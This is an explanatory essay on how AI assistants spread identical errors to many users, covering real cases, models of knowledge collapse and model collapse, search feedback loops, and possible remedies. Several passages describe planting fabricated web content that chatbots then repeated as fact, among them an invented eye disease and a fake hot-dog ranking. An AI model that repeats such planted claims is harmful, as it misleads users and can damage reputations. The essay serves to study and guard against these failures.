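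People who ask an assistant about history are usually in a weaker position than the novices, who could examine the scan for themselves and had strong incentives to be accurate. Someone who asks who invented the radio may have nothing to compare the answer with. The group that trained with the AI and then diagnosed without it is closer to people remembering what an assistant once explained. Its accuracy rose, but the shortfall also grew slightly, from 5.1 to 6.4 points. Learning from the same AI does not always make people's mistakes more alike, though. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI for 15 scans made fewer shared errors on the next 15, without its help, than people who had never used it.

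A shared mistake can also be easier to find and correct than many separate ones. If 50 people in a town hold 50 different wrong beliefs about a medicine, a doctor has to discover and answer each one. If they all got the same wrong answer from one assistant, a single complaint could lead the company to correct it for everyone who asks later, though that wouldn't change what earlier users remember.

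### Wrong answers that reached many people

Adrian Holovaty runs Soundslice, a website that turns pictures of sheet music into music people can play back. In 2025, he noticed in the error logs that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations. The screenshots contained guitar tablature typed as plain text, which the site had never supported. As Holovaty (2025) explains in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, ChatGPT had been telling users to go to Soundslice to hear such tablature. The company eventually built the missing feature.

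This case offers unusually good evidence that people believed the error, because they opened accounts and tried to use a feature that did not exist. Nobody surveyed them, though, and Holovaty gives no count. The repetition also helped him find the cause, since a hundred different misunderstandings would have looked like ordinary noise in the logs.

A false AI summary had more serious consequences for the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. Google's AI Overview called him a convicted sex offender, and in December 2025 a First Nation near Halifax cancelled one of his concerts. The organizers later apologized publicly, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM. MacIsaac said the summary drew on articles about another man with the same last name. He is suing Google, and Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reports his claim, not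 yet tested in court, that several community members had complained after seeing the summaries. If the claim is accurate, the organizers heard the same accusation from several people who had all read it on Google. Nobody has measured how many readers believed the accusation, or how many still do after the apology.

In two other cases, people planted the error deliberately as a test. Early in 2024, the Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and described it in two blog posts and two fake research papers. One paper included an explicit statement that it was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "relatively rare", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was advising users on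 whether their symptoms fitted.

Those answers don't show how many people came across the disease in ordinary use. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that when she described only the symptoms, bixonimania came up after she had ruled out more common explanations. Most patients with sore eyes would probably have stopped at conjunctivitis or allergies. A peer-reviewed journal article later described the condition as real, so the error reached at least some researchers, who may have believed in it or may have cited a paper without reading it. Nobody measured what the chatbots' users came to believe.

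In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a fake article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, though Claude was not, according to Futurism. A single page was enough, probably because no other page discussed the subject. If someone had checked ChatGPT's answer with Gemini, Gemini would have seemed to confirm it.

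The correction seems to have spread in the same way. Later that month, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer from another assistant, Grok, that described Germain's article as deliberately fake. This single answer does not show what ChatGPT or Gemini displayed by then. Nobody studied whether any users believed Germain's claim, and few people are likely to have asked about it before the story became news.

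Errors can also recur without anyone planting them. In December 2025, academic journal editor Ben Williamson received a manuscript that cited an article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication" (Williamson, 2026, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*). The nonexistent article, also attributed to Nelli Piattoeva, had 43 citations on Google Scholar, according to a post quoted in Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*.

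Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes an analysis of this citation, which found that invented sources follow predictable patterns. Models combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords that often occur together, so researchers who have never met can receive the same fictional article. Tay notes that nonexistent references circulated long before language models, so some of the 43 may instead have copied this one from each other's reference lists.

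In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill report a *Nature* analysis suggesting that tens of thousands of 2025 publications may contain invalid references generated by AI. Most of these could be separate errors, each in one paper. Authors who cite an article presumably think it exists, but nobody appears to have asked them or tested what their readers remember.

Spiro used forecasts from the website Metaculus to try to measure directly whether errors that models share had spread to people. Three models' errors on 568 questions were strongly correlated. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, Spiro compared the community's forecasts from before November 2022 with those from February 2023 onward. The forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, but they had also moved toward the truth, and after accounting for that, Spiro detected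 no influence from the models.

This test had little chance of finding one. It would have detected an effect of the estimated size only about 23% of the time, and the forecasters had little reason to copy the models, which were much less accurate than they were. The later forecasts also began only two months after ChatGPT's release, before any of the three tested models existed. Spiro did find that the models' errors by topic resembled those people had made before ChatGPT, although the comparison covered only five topics. If that holds up, some of the errors assistants now repeat to everyone were already widely shared when the models learned them.

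## Can the assistants' errors feed back and become permanent?

An assistant's mistake can outlast the conversation it appeared in. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong year for a local flood, a user copies it into a blog post, and a company later collects the post to train a new model. The new model's training data then includes one more source with the wrong year. The post can also affect the current model's answers, because a web search may return it when someone else asks about the flood. Users who remember the wrong year may also repeat it to people who have never used an assistant, and those people may write it down.

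*Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the feedback loop through AI training from the one through a community's speech and writing, which needs no retraining. In the second loop, people and institutions choose what to repeat, so they can drop the error. Both loops would take years to play out, and researchers have mostly studied them with mathematical models and simulations.

### When the common answer is cheaper

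*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and a narrowing of what they think is worth looking for. By this definition, a letter in an archive is effectively lost if everyone thinks it isn't worth the trip.

In Peterson's model, 25 people repeatedly decide whether to learn something, and how. They can learn the traditional way, such as by reading a whole book, or get an answer from an AI with less effort. Everything there is to know forms roughly a bell curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge at the edges. The traditional method draws a random item from the whole curve, while the AI draws only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent draws from either method.

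People get a larger reward when their draw brings public knowledge closer to the true curve. Rare knowledge therefore becomes more valuable as it grows scarcer, which gives people a reason to seek it out again. But they can judge the two methods only by the rewards they got from each in earlier rounds.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the true curve on a scale from 0, where the two are identical, to 1, where they don't overlap. These are the gaps after nine generations:

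| Price of an AI answer | Gap between public knowledge and the truth |
|---|---|
| Same as the traditional method | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

Peterson says the 20% discount leaves public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth. The paper gives 3.2 times for the 50% discount, although the gaps themselves imply more than four.

The model depends on AI answers being easier to get than traditional ones, as well as narrower. When both are equally easy to get, people soon notice that the traditional method gives better results, and they rarely use the AI. The assumption about ease is realistic, since an assistant answers in seconds and a book takes days to read. The assumption about narrowness is much more extreme, because the cut-off removes more than 40% of the curve. When Peterson moved the cut-off out to two standard deviations, so that the AI missed only very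 rare knowledge, the effect almost disappeared.

Real models seldom mention some things that aren't rare. Peterson repeatedly asked two small models to list twenty languages. They mentioned Italian, which has about 68 million speakers, hundreds of times, but a sign language only once, though about 72 million people use one.

In the model, the loss compounds only when new generations replace old ones, because each generation takes the public knowledge it inherits as the full range and searches within it. If the same people stay throughout, public knowledge loses some of its rare material and then remains stable. A "generation" could also be a step in a chain of AI systems, as when someone reads an AI summary of an article written by another AI. Even when the loss compounds, people who quickly learn which source is more worthwhile can offset much of the damage. The model doesn't include false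 claims, so it describes how a society could lose the right answer but not how it would come to hold a wrong one.

### An AI that averages everyone's beliefs

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model a society that can settle on a wrong answer. They build on the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, in which people repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of the people around them. Each person starts with an imprecise but unbiased estimate of some quantity, such as the attendance at a rally, and receives no new information afterwards. The best available estimate is therefore the plain average of everyone's starting beliefs.

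The researchers add an AI that learns from people's beliefs and reports back to them. In each round, both sides update:

person's new belief = (1 − β) × average of people's beliefs + β × AI's output

AI's new output = ρ × AI's previous output + (1 − ρ) × average of people's beliefs

Here β is how much a person relies on the AI, and ρ is how slowly the AI changes. If ρ is close to 1, the AI's output hardly changes from one round to the next. Both lines use weighted averages. In the first, the weights are how much attention a person gives to each of the others. In the second, they are training weights, meaning how much each person's beliefs count in the AI's training data. Someone who posts online every day would have a larger training weight than someone who never does. In the opening round, the AI averages the starting beliefs while people listen only to each other.

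Suppose two people estimate last night's lowest temperature, one at 10 degrees and the other at 0, so the best estimate is 5. Each weights their own belief and the other person's equally, and gives the AI a weight of 0.2. The AI's training gives the first person's belief a weight of 0.9 and the second's 0.1, and ρ is 0.5.

| Round | AI's output | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 10 | 0 |
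| 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6.04 | 6.04 |
| 4 | 6.22 | 6.11 | 6.11 |
| Long run | 6.14 | 6.14 | 6.14 |

The AI's first output is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Meanwhile the two people talk and agree on 5, and without the AI they would have stayed there. In the second round, each of them moves to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8, and the AI moves to 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7. They eventually meet at

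(0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 5) / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 6.14

The training weights cause the whole error. If the AI had weighted the two people equally, its first output would have been 5 and nothing would have changed after that. The error is permanent because no one in the model ever gets new information, such as a thermometer reading.

The example shows that the AI can change what the two people agree on. It cannot show whether an AI makes people more alike, because the two end up agreeing with or without the AI, as everyone eventually does in models of this kind.

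The paper's main theorem is instead about how fast the AI should update. (The temperature example can't illustrate it. With those numbers, slower updating makes the error larger because the AI's lopsided first output persists for longer.) The theorem applies to a society with a majority and a minority, where people talk mostly within their own group. Majority views already have too much influence, because members of the majority keep hearing them from each other. An AI could correct this if its training weights favoured the minority by the right amount, but its makers don't know exactly how separate the two groups are or how much each relies on the AI.

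Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for training weights that would improve the final belief across a whole range of such conditions. They proved that these weights exist if the AI updates slowly enough, but that there are practically none above a certain speed. A fast AI stays close to people's current beliefs, which already reflect the majority's excess influence and the AI's own earlier output, and it feeds both back to everyone.

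With some training weights, a fast AI may still leave a particular society better informed. The theorem rules out only weights that help under all the conditions the researchers considered, some of which are extreme. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range of conditions has to include societies where two members of the same group are more than 40 times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. The researchers say they chose such limits to simplify the proof, and that the result may hold without them.

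Another result gives the point at which unbalanced training data does harm, assuming both groups rely on the AI equally. If the majority is twice the size of the minority (about 67% of the population) and has more than 80% of the training weight, the final belief is worse than it would be without the AI, and it gets worse the more the groups keep apart. When people use the AI only a little, favouring the minority instead helps if the groups are moderately separate, but it can do harm if they mix freely or hardly mix at all.

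The paper also compares one AI for everyone with several local ones. Suppose people on the coast know about floods and people in the hills know about landslides. One local AI learns about floods only from the coast, and another learns about landslides only from the hills. The paper proves that beliefs on both subjects are then more accurate than they would be with no AI. Replacing the two with a single AI that has one set of training weights makes beliefs less accurate on at least one subject, because the weights that suit floods are wrong for landslides.

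Part of this result follows from the model's assumptions. People who know nothing about a subject are treated as if they believed the value was zero, so including them always pulls the average away from the truth. The model also assumes that someone knows which group to learn from. A real company could give more weight to geologists on landslides and to harbour records on floods, which the single AI in the model cannot do.

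### When good advice removes the reason to learn

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents another model involving two of the same economists. It reaches a bleaker result even though the AI's answers contain no errors, because the problem comes from the advice being good.

Someone investing her savings needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of her own situation, such as how soon she will need the money. Studying the subject gives her some of both. She may also add a little to public knowledge, for instance by explaining on a forum what she learned, but her reward comes from her own investment. If an AI gives her excellent personal advice, she has less reason to study, and the forum doesn't get her explanation.

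General knowledge needs constant renewal because the world changes. In the model it develops as follows:

1 / (next period's knowledge) = 1 / (this period's knowledge + what people's effort adds) + change in the world

Suppose knowledge stands at 4 and people's effort adds 4, for a total of 8. Uncertainty is the inverse of knowledge, so it is 1/8. Change in the world adds another 1/8, which brings uncertainty to 1/4 and knowledge back to 4. If good advice from an AI halves what people add, from 4 to 2, knowledge falls to about 3.4 and then 3.2. It would level off at about 3.1 if people kept adding 2. But in the model, studying your own situation is worth less when general knowledge is poor, so as knowledge falls, people study less, and it falls further.

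The outcome depends on how strongly people react to a smaller reward for studying. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, general knowledge settles at a lower level but doesn't disappear. If effort falls by more than 4%, the society may have two possible futures, one with a good deal of general knowledge and one with none, and it moves toward the second if it starts with too little. Once the AI's advice passes a certain level of accuracy, only the future without general knowledge remains. The advice is then also worthless, because under the model's assumptions personal advice has no value to someone without general knowledge.

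Effort that sensitive would be unusual, since a 10% cut in the reward would have to make people study over a third less. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate how sensitive effort really is, though it suggests that professions with compulsory training, such as medicine, are less vulnerable. To support the first step in the argument, it cites studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and on Wikipedia articles that ChatGPT can easily replace. Those studies suggest that people contribute less to shared sources when they have an AI to ask, but they don't show that programmers as a group now know less.

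Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in this model are all identical, live for a single period and learn only for their own benefit. Real generations overlap. Robbins cites research on human evolution that found about a third of adult women in every population studied are past childbearing age and still productive, and much of their work supports younger people. A retired engineer who trains apprentices isn't doing it to improve her own decisions, so good advice from an AI won't make her stop. Even a few people like her would keep adding to general knowledge, so it could no longer fall to zero.

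One of the economists' own extensions of their model supports this objection. When they added a constant supply of new knowledge from AI itself, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check, the model no longer had an end state with no knowledge. The retired engineer would have the same effect. However, better personal advice still lowered general knowledge in that extension, so the objection rules out the total collapse but not the decline. And if today's beginners study less, there may be fewer experienced people to pass on knowledge in thirty years.

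### Models that learn from models

In these models of society, the AI learns from people. Language models also learn from text that other language models wrote. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) treats this as a separate form of copying. When language models train repeatedly on such text, their output can become less varied and eventually turn into nonsense, which computer scientists call model collapse.

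*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) explains the cause with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a 73% chance that at least one number never comes up. If you then make a new die that matches those ten rolls, the missing number can never come up again. Language models trained on other models' output lose rare words and facts in the same way, because a sample of that output leaves some of them out. Peterson reproduces an example from the best-known experiment, by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. By the ninth generation, a small model was continuing a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

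In that example, each generation trained on text from the one before, but companies can instead keep their older human text and add to it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that collapse doesn't occur when AI text accumulates alongside human text instead of replacing it. But *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that although accumulation can prevent collapse, some models would collapse badly anyway. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop improving as its training data grows even if only 0.1% of that data is AI text.

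*Position* (2025) argues that AI text on the internet is unlikely to make future models useless, but that they will probably lose some rare material, though nobody knows how much. This smaller loss matters more for shared errors, because when most websites repeat a wrong date, the right date is rare. A model could lose the right date even while improving in most respects.

Training several different models might slow the loss. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. Every group received the same total amount of Wikipedia text, so each model in the group of 16 had only a sixteenth of it. Each group's models then generated new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the same models and trained them again, for ten rounds in all. After each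 round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

The single model did best at first, because it had the most text to learn from, but it soon got worse. The group of 16 began badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. When the researchers used models almost three times as large, the single model deteriorated more sharply and the group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but it hardly changed which group did best.

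Hodel and West give two reasons why the larger groups held up. The models in a group can partly repair each other, because one model's text may contain something another has lost. Each model also trained on less of the bad text, which would help even if the models were all alike. They found that the amount of training text didn't explain the whole difference.

The result is only weak evidence that today's market, with its three large companies, is safe. Each model in the experiment started from different text, whereas companies train their models on much of the same internet, and those models make many of the same mistakes. Even the larger models in the experiment were thousands of times smaller than current ones. Wright and colleagues found that outside the laboratory, the answers of most model families have so far grown more varied.

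### Assistants that find their own answers

An error can return through web search much sooner, because nobody has to train a new model. Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing firm Graphite Growth, simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They started with 1,019 questions and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in answering them. A model answered each question ten times from those pages. The researchers then had the model rewrite one or more of its answers as online articles. They added these articles to the sources, or replaced some of the original sources with them, and asked the question again.

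In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the ten answers to the same question ended up essentially the same. When asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different lists. After five rounds, all ten lists named the same people. In one version of the test, a single article by the model raised the share of questions with one uniform answer from 3% to 23%. In the most realistic version, where the model's articles competed with the original pages in a search, about three quarters of the simulations still ended in one answer. The models cited their own articles more often than other sources, even when their own were no better.

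Chance partly determined which answer won. The Twitch question ended with a different list in each of nine runs. For the question about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* was in all ten answers at the start and in none at the end. There is only one internet, so if this happened outside a simulation, everyone who asked would get the same answer, even though it had won partly by chance.

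The simulations leave out much that would slow the process. One model wrote all the new articles, and no people published anything during the runs. They also excluded questions with a single correct answer, so the results show how a list of favourites could become fixed but not how a wrong date could. For a factual question, an article with an error would have to compete with all the pages that have the right answer. Obscure subjects are more vulnerable because they may have no such pages, as with the invented eye condition bixonimania.

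Some of the conditions for such a loop exist. Druck and Smith used AI-detection software to check the pages that ChatGPT cited in answering their questions. The software classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. In June, the share was 45.8% for questions about the best products, businesses and places, where marketers try to influence the answers, and 27.5% for more general requests for advice.

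The web as a whole contains less AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined more than five million pages and found AI text on nearly 25% of them by August 2026. It was least common on the pages most central to the web's network of links, and less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones. A search engine that favours central pages could therefore keep out some of the AI text. But search can also increase the share of AI text that people see. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) filled 67% of a collection of documents with polished AI-written articles, which then made up more than 80% of what the search displayed.

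The accuracy of the answers nevertheless stayed about the same in that experiment. Accurate AI articles can crowd out other sources without making anyone less well informed. The danger comes later, if one of the remaining sources is wrong and no independent page contradicts it. A company that monitored only the accuracy of its assistant's answers would not notice the loss of other sources until then.

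### Do users and models lock in each other's beliefs?

People can also mistake their own beliefs for independent confirmation. Suppose many users tell an assistant that a bridge opened in 1890, and the assistant's developer trains the next version on their conversations. When that version tells them the bridge opened in 1890, they feel surer, although it learned the date only from them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that such double counting will eventually lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

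In their model, everyone tries to estimate a number and gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement of it in every round. The AI combines what its users believe and reports the result back, and the users treat the report as separate evidence. Beliefs end up at a false value if

number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1

A weight of 1 means treating the other side's belief as being as reliable as it appears. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough for early errors to grow faster than new measurements can correct them. If people and the AI rely on each other little enough to stay below the limit, new measurements eventually bring everyone to the true value.

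If the AI gives each new user as much weight as the earlier ones, the formula seems to make lock-in certain for an assistant with a billion users. But the researchers point out that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If an AI did the same and divided a total weight of 5 among all its users, the number of users would no longer matter, and lock-in would occur only if users gave the AI a weight above 0.2.

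The researchers also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people and an authority they consulted. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the simulated people started with a range of views and ended near one extreme. But the researchers had set how much these people trusted the authority, and the people never encountered new evidence, so their agreement is weak evidence of how real users would behave.

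The most direct evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues' analysis of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts from people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They then measured diversity by how far apart two randomly picked concepts tended to be. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They reasoned that if the feedback loop exists, diversity should take a sudden turn downward whenever the site switches to a new version of the model, because the new version has learned from more recent human data.

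| Test | Change in diversity |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 conversations | Fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 conversations | Rose |
| Three switches to a new model version | Turned downward each time |
| Effect of the switches within individual heavy users | Fell, but could be chance (p = 0.07) |

The results also depend on how one measures diversity. When the researchers included every subject, diversity in the GPT-3.5 conversations fell over the year instead of rising. For the last of the three switches, several alternative measures showed no reliable change, and one suggested an increase. Among heavy users, all six versions of the analysis showed a fall, but it was statistically significant in only two. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may sometimes have risen because people found more varied uses for the models.

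The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why users' messages became less diverse after the switches to new model versions. Nobody randomly assigned people to old and new versions, so something else that changed around the same dates could be responsible. People may also bring different tasks to a new version because it handles some of them better. If a new version gives more uniform answers, users' messages could become less varied even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users.

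The study also measured the topics people wrote about, which are only loosely connected to their beliefs. A thousand users who all ask about abortion may disagree completely about it, but their messages would still count as uniform. The falls are consistent with a loop between users and models, but they don't show that any false belief became fixed.

Keeping AI-written text out of training data would not break such a loop. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that models may influence people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. A woman might learn the wrong year of the flood from an assistant and repeat it in memoirs she writes herself, and software that detects AI text would have no reason to flag it. Researchers have not yet studied what happens when writing that has become more uniform through this influence is used to train the next models.

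## What could keep a shared assistant from producing shared errors?

Developers can try to prevent shared errors by changing the answers assistants give or by offering people more than one independent assistant. Users can change how they consult assistants, and companies and regulators can look for errors and correct them. Researchers have tested few of these remedies for their effect on shared errors, so much of the evidence comes from studies of related problems.

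### When answers should vary

If a thousand people ask for a short story idea, a thousand different answers can all be good. But variety is harmful on settled facts, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell, because it means some people got a wrong answer. It does help if different assistants make different mistakes, because one assistant's answer can then expose another's error.

Many questions have a right answer that the assistant can't be sure of. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a bridge opened in 1911 and 40% likely that it opened in 1912. An assistant that always answers 1911 has a 60% chance of making everyone right and a 40% chance of making everyone wrong. If it instead answers 1911 60% of the time and 1912 40% of the time, its users will never all be wrong together, but on average only 52% of them will be right (0.6² + 0.4²). It would do better to give everyone both years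 and the odds.

On a contested question, such as who invented the radio, an assistant could credit Marconi in half its answers and Popov in the other half. Beliefs would stay varied across the population, but each person would know only one side. If every answer explained the dispute, people's memories would become more alike but also more accurate. However, it is hard to decide which questions are contested. Some assistants treated blame for the war in Ukraine as a matter of perspective, even though the facts were clear.

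### Wider sources

Wright and colleagues found that letting a model search the web makes its answers more varied on average. A developer could go further by having the assistant search in the language of the place a question is about, such as Amharic as well as English for an event in Ethiopia, and by discarding pages that copy others. Ten pages based on one press release all repeat its mistakes, while two independently researched pages can contradict each other.

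Each extra search takes time and money, and translation can add errors. A wider search also finds more falsehoods, including ones that people planted, like the hot-dog ranking. Local sources aren't always more accurate. A search in Russian about Bucha, for example, would return many pages with the Kremlin's version. An assistant that draws on more varied sources therefore also needs some way to check their reliability.

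### Rewarding variety in training

The later training that makes a model more helpful often makes its answers more alike. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tried to prevent this with a method called DARLING. During training, the model writes eight answers to each request. A second model scores their quality, and a third sorts them into groups that mean the same thing. Each answer's variety score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is

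reward = quality × variety

Training multiplies the two scores, so an answer gets a low reward if it is either bad or the same as all the others. Before this training, a large Llama model recommended Amazon all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet. Afterwards, it recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with different reasons each time.

The table shows results for a smaller Llama model. The quality score is the share of comparisons the model won on a standard test, with GPT-4o as the judge.

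| Training | Distinct answers per request | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Further training for quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Further training with DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the variety, while DARLING kept it and produced better answers. Li and colleagues also used DARLING to train two other models on competition mathematics. The models' first-try accuracy was 3.5 and 1.9 percentage points higher than with training for quality alone, probably because they explored more ways of solving each problem. On one set of hard requests, however, the small Llama model scored 31.1% with DARLING and 33.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

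These results don't show how the method would affect answers about facts. Suppose seven of eight answers give the right year for the fall of the Berlin Wall and one gives a wrong year. The judge scores each right answer 0.9 and gives the wrong one 0.3 for being well written. Each right answer differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward is 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13. The wrong answer differs from all seven, so its reward is 0.3 × 1, or 0.3, and training would push the model toward the error.

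The mathematics experiment avoided this because software checked every solution and gave wrong ones a quality score of zero. The method is therefore safest where a developer can check the answers or where many answers are good. The measure of variety also matters, because when the researchers rewarded unusual strings of words instead of different meanings, the models earned the reward by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was.

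An easier approach is to change the instructions a model receives. Li and colleagues cite two evaluations in which such instructions often made answers more varied but worse. In one refinement, the model first identifies the type of task and then chooses an instruction that suits it. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), a newspaper report on work by researchers at Meta and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of an algebra problem, where the model might be told to show several ways of solving it. The methods vary while the answer stays the same. The report describes the quality as unchanged but gives no figures.

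Both approaches vary one model's answers without making different companies' models less alike, so two assistants could still give the same false date.

### More than one assistant

Suppose one assistant is right 95% of the time and another 90%. If everyone uses the first, everyone gets the same wrong answer to 5% of questions. If half the users switch to the second, the average share of wrong answers rises to 7.5%, but the chance that everyone is wrong about a given question falls to 0.5%, provided the two assistants' errors are unrelated. If the second is wrong whenever the first is, that chance stays at 5%, and switching only increases the number of wrong answers people get.

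Competition therefore protects people only to the extent that competitors make different mistakes. At the error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine models, three assistants are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 2.2. A fourth or fifth company that trains on the same web pages and copies its rivals' methods would add very little protection. A less accurate assistant that draws on a national library's unpublished archives, or on its own index of the web, could add more.

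Companies have little reason to pay for that kind of independence. Their customers want the most accurate assistant, and Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate models had the most similar errors. Governments or public broadcasters could pay for an independent model, but it would help only if people used it, at least to check important answers.

Platforms could instead show different AI signals to different users. When Lu and colleagues simulated this for news stories, the crowd's judgments stayed more informative, whether the AI was weak or strong. In the underlying theory, each user's signal has an independent chance of being wrong. Asking the same model again for each user wouldn't make the errors independent, because a model that has learned a false date will usually repeat it.

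Lu and colleagues also suggest using disagreement as a warning that the AI may be wrong. In their theory, a crowd takes longer on average to settle on a view when the AI is wrong, so a platform could send the slowest cases to an expert. This works mainly when people still give weight to their own impressions. Assistant users seldom see each other's judgments, but a company could watch for answers that many users dispute.

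In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of an AI that averages people's beliefs, local or topic-specific systems also improved learning, and slower updating made improvement easier to achieve. In practice, however, slower updating can delay corrections. A company that retrains its AI every two years may take up to two years to remove a false date from it, although it can correct some errors sooner through web search or extra instructions.

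### What users can do

People who write down their own answer before asking the assistant can compare it with the assistant's. Writing it first may also reduce the assistant's influence, since the AI verdict in the news experiment swayed people more when they saw it before forming their own impression.

The habit doesn't help people who know nothing about the subject, and it can make others less accurate if they become attached to a wrong guess. It suits subjects people already know something about, such as events they lived through.

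Assistants could also show their sources more clearly, but few people seem to use those sources. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that displayed web links beside its summaries. Once people had the summary, they weren't motivated to look at the original sources, and they still ended up with shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary Google results.

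People in that experiment were learning about a topic and may have had no reason to suspect a mistake. Someone who doubts an answer about a medicine might be more willing to open a link. Links can also help people who never click on them. Suppose 100,000 people receive the same wrong answer, 1% open the source, and one in ten of those notices the mistake and reports it. The company then gets 100 reports, which is enough to alert it to the mistake if it reads them.

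Melumad plans to study "healthy frictions", small obstacles that get people to do more of the work themselves. An assistant might ask the user to guess before it answers, or show two conflicting sources for the user to compare. These ideas are mostly untested, and they could use up a lot of time. A ten-second delay on each of 600 million ChatGPT searches a day, the rough estimate for July 2025, would add up to about 1.7 million hours a day. Many users would also switch to an assistant without the delay.

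Melumad recommends using assistants for quick factual answers and keeping friction for deeper learning. That makes sense for someone who wants to learn gardening, but shared errors can also pass unnoticed in quick factual answers. An assistant could reserve friction for answers that are uncertain and important, such as the dose of a medicine, but it would miss errors in answers that the model wrongly treats as certain.

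### Correcting people who have already asked

Fixing the model won't help people who asked before the fix unless they ask again, and few people look up something they think they already know.

People may go on using false information even after they see it corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later read a correction that the closet had been empty. Many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, although most remembered the correction. They did so less when the reports gave another cause, such as arson.

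One explanation is that people build an account of how an event happened, and removing a piece leaves a gap. If nothing else explains the smoke, people think of the paint again. A correction should therefore supply a replacement. "The flood was in 1911, and a newspaper misprinted the year" should work better than "Our answer about the flood was unreliable". The experiments by Spearing and colleagues also support correcting the specific claim.

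A company could send such corrections to everyone who received the wrong answer, much as carmakers write to owners about a faulty brake. Suppose 10,000 people received the wrong year and 2,500 still remember it. If 40% of those 2,500 read the notice and 60% of those readers change their minds, the notice corrects 600 people and leaves 1,900 with the wrong year. It also doesn't reach people who heard the wrong year only from a friend.

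To send notices, the company would have to search old conversations. Many users regard these as private, and some will have deleted theirs. Frequent notices about trivial mistakes would also teach people to ignore them. Notices make most sense for errors that could injure someone or damage their reputation, like the false accusation against Ashley MacIsaac.

A public error log would reach fewer of the people affected but would help others. It would list each false claim, the correct answer, the dates when the assistant gave the wrong one and the cause, if known. Teachers and journalists could consult it, and rival companies could check whether their own models make the same mistake. The log would need careful wording, because assistants that search the web would read it too. If the false claim and its correction were on separate pages, an assistant might find only the false claim.

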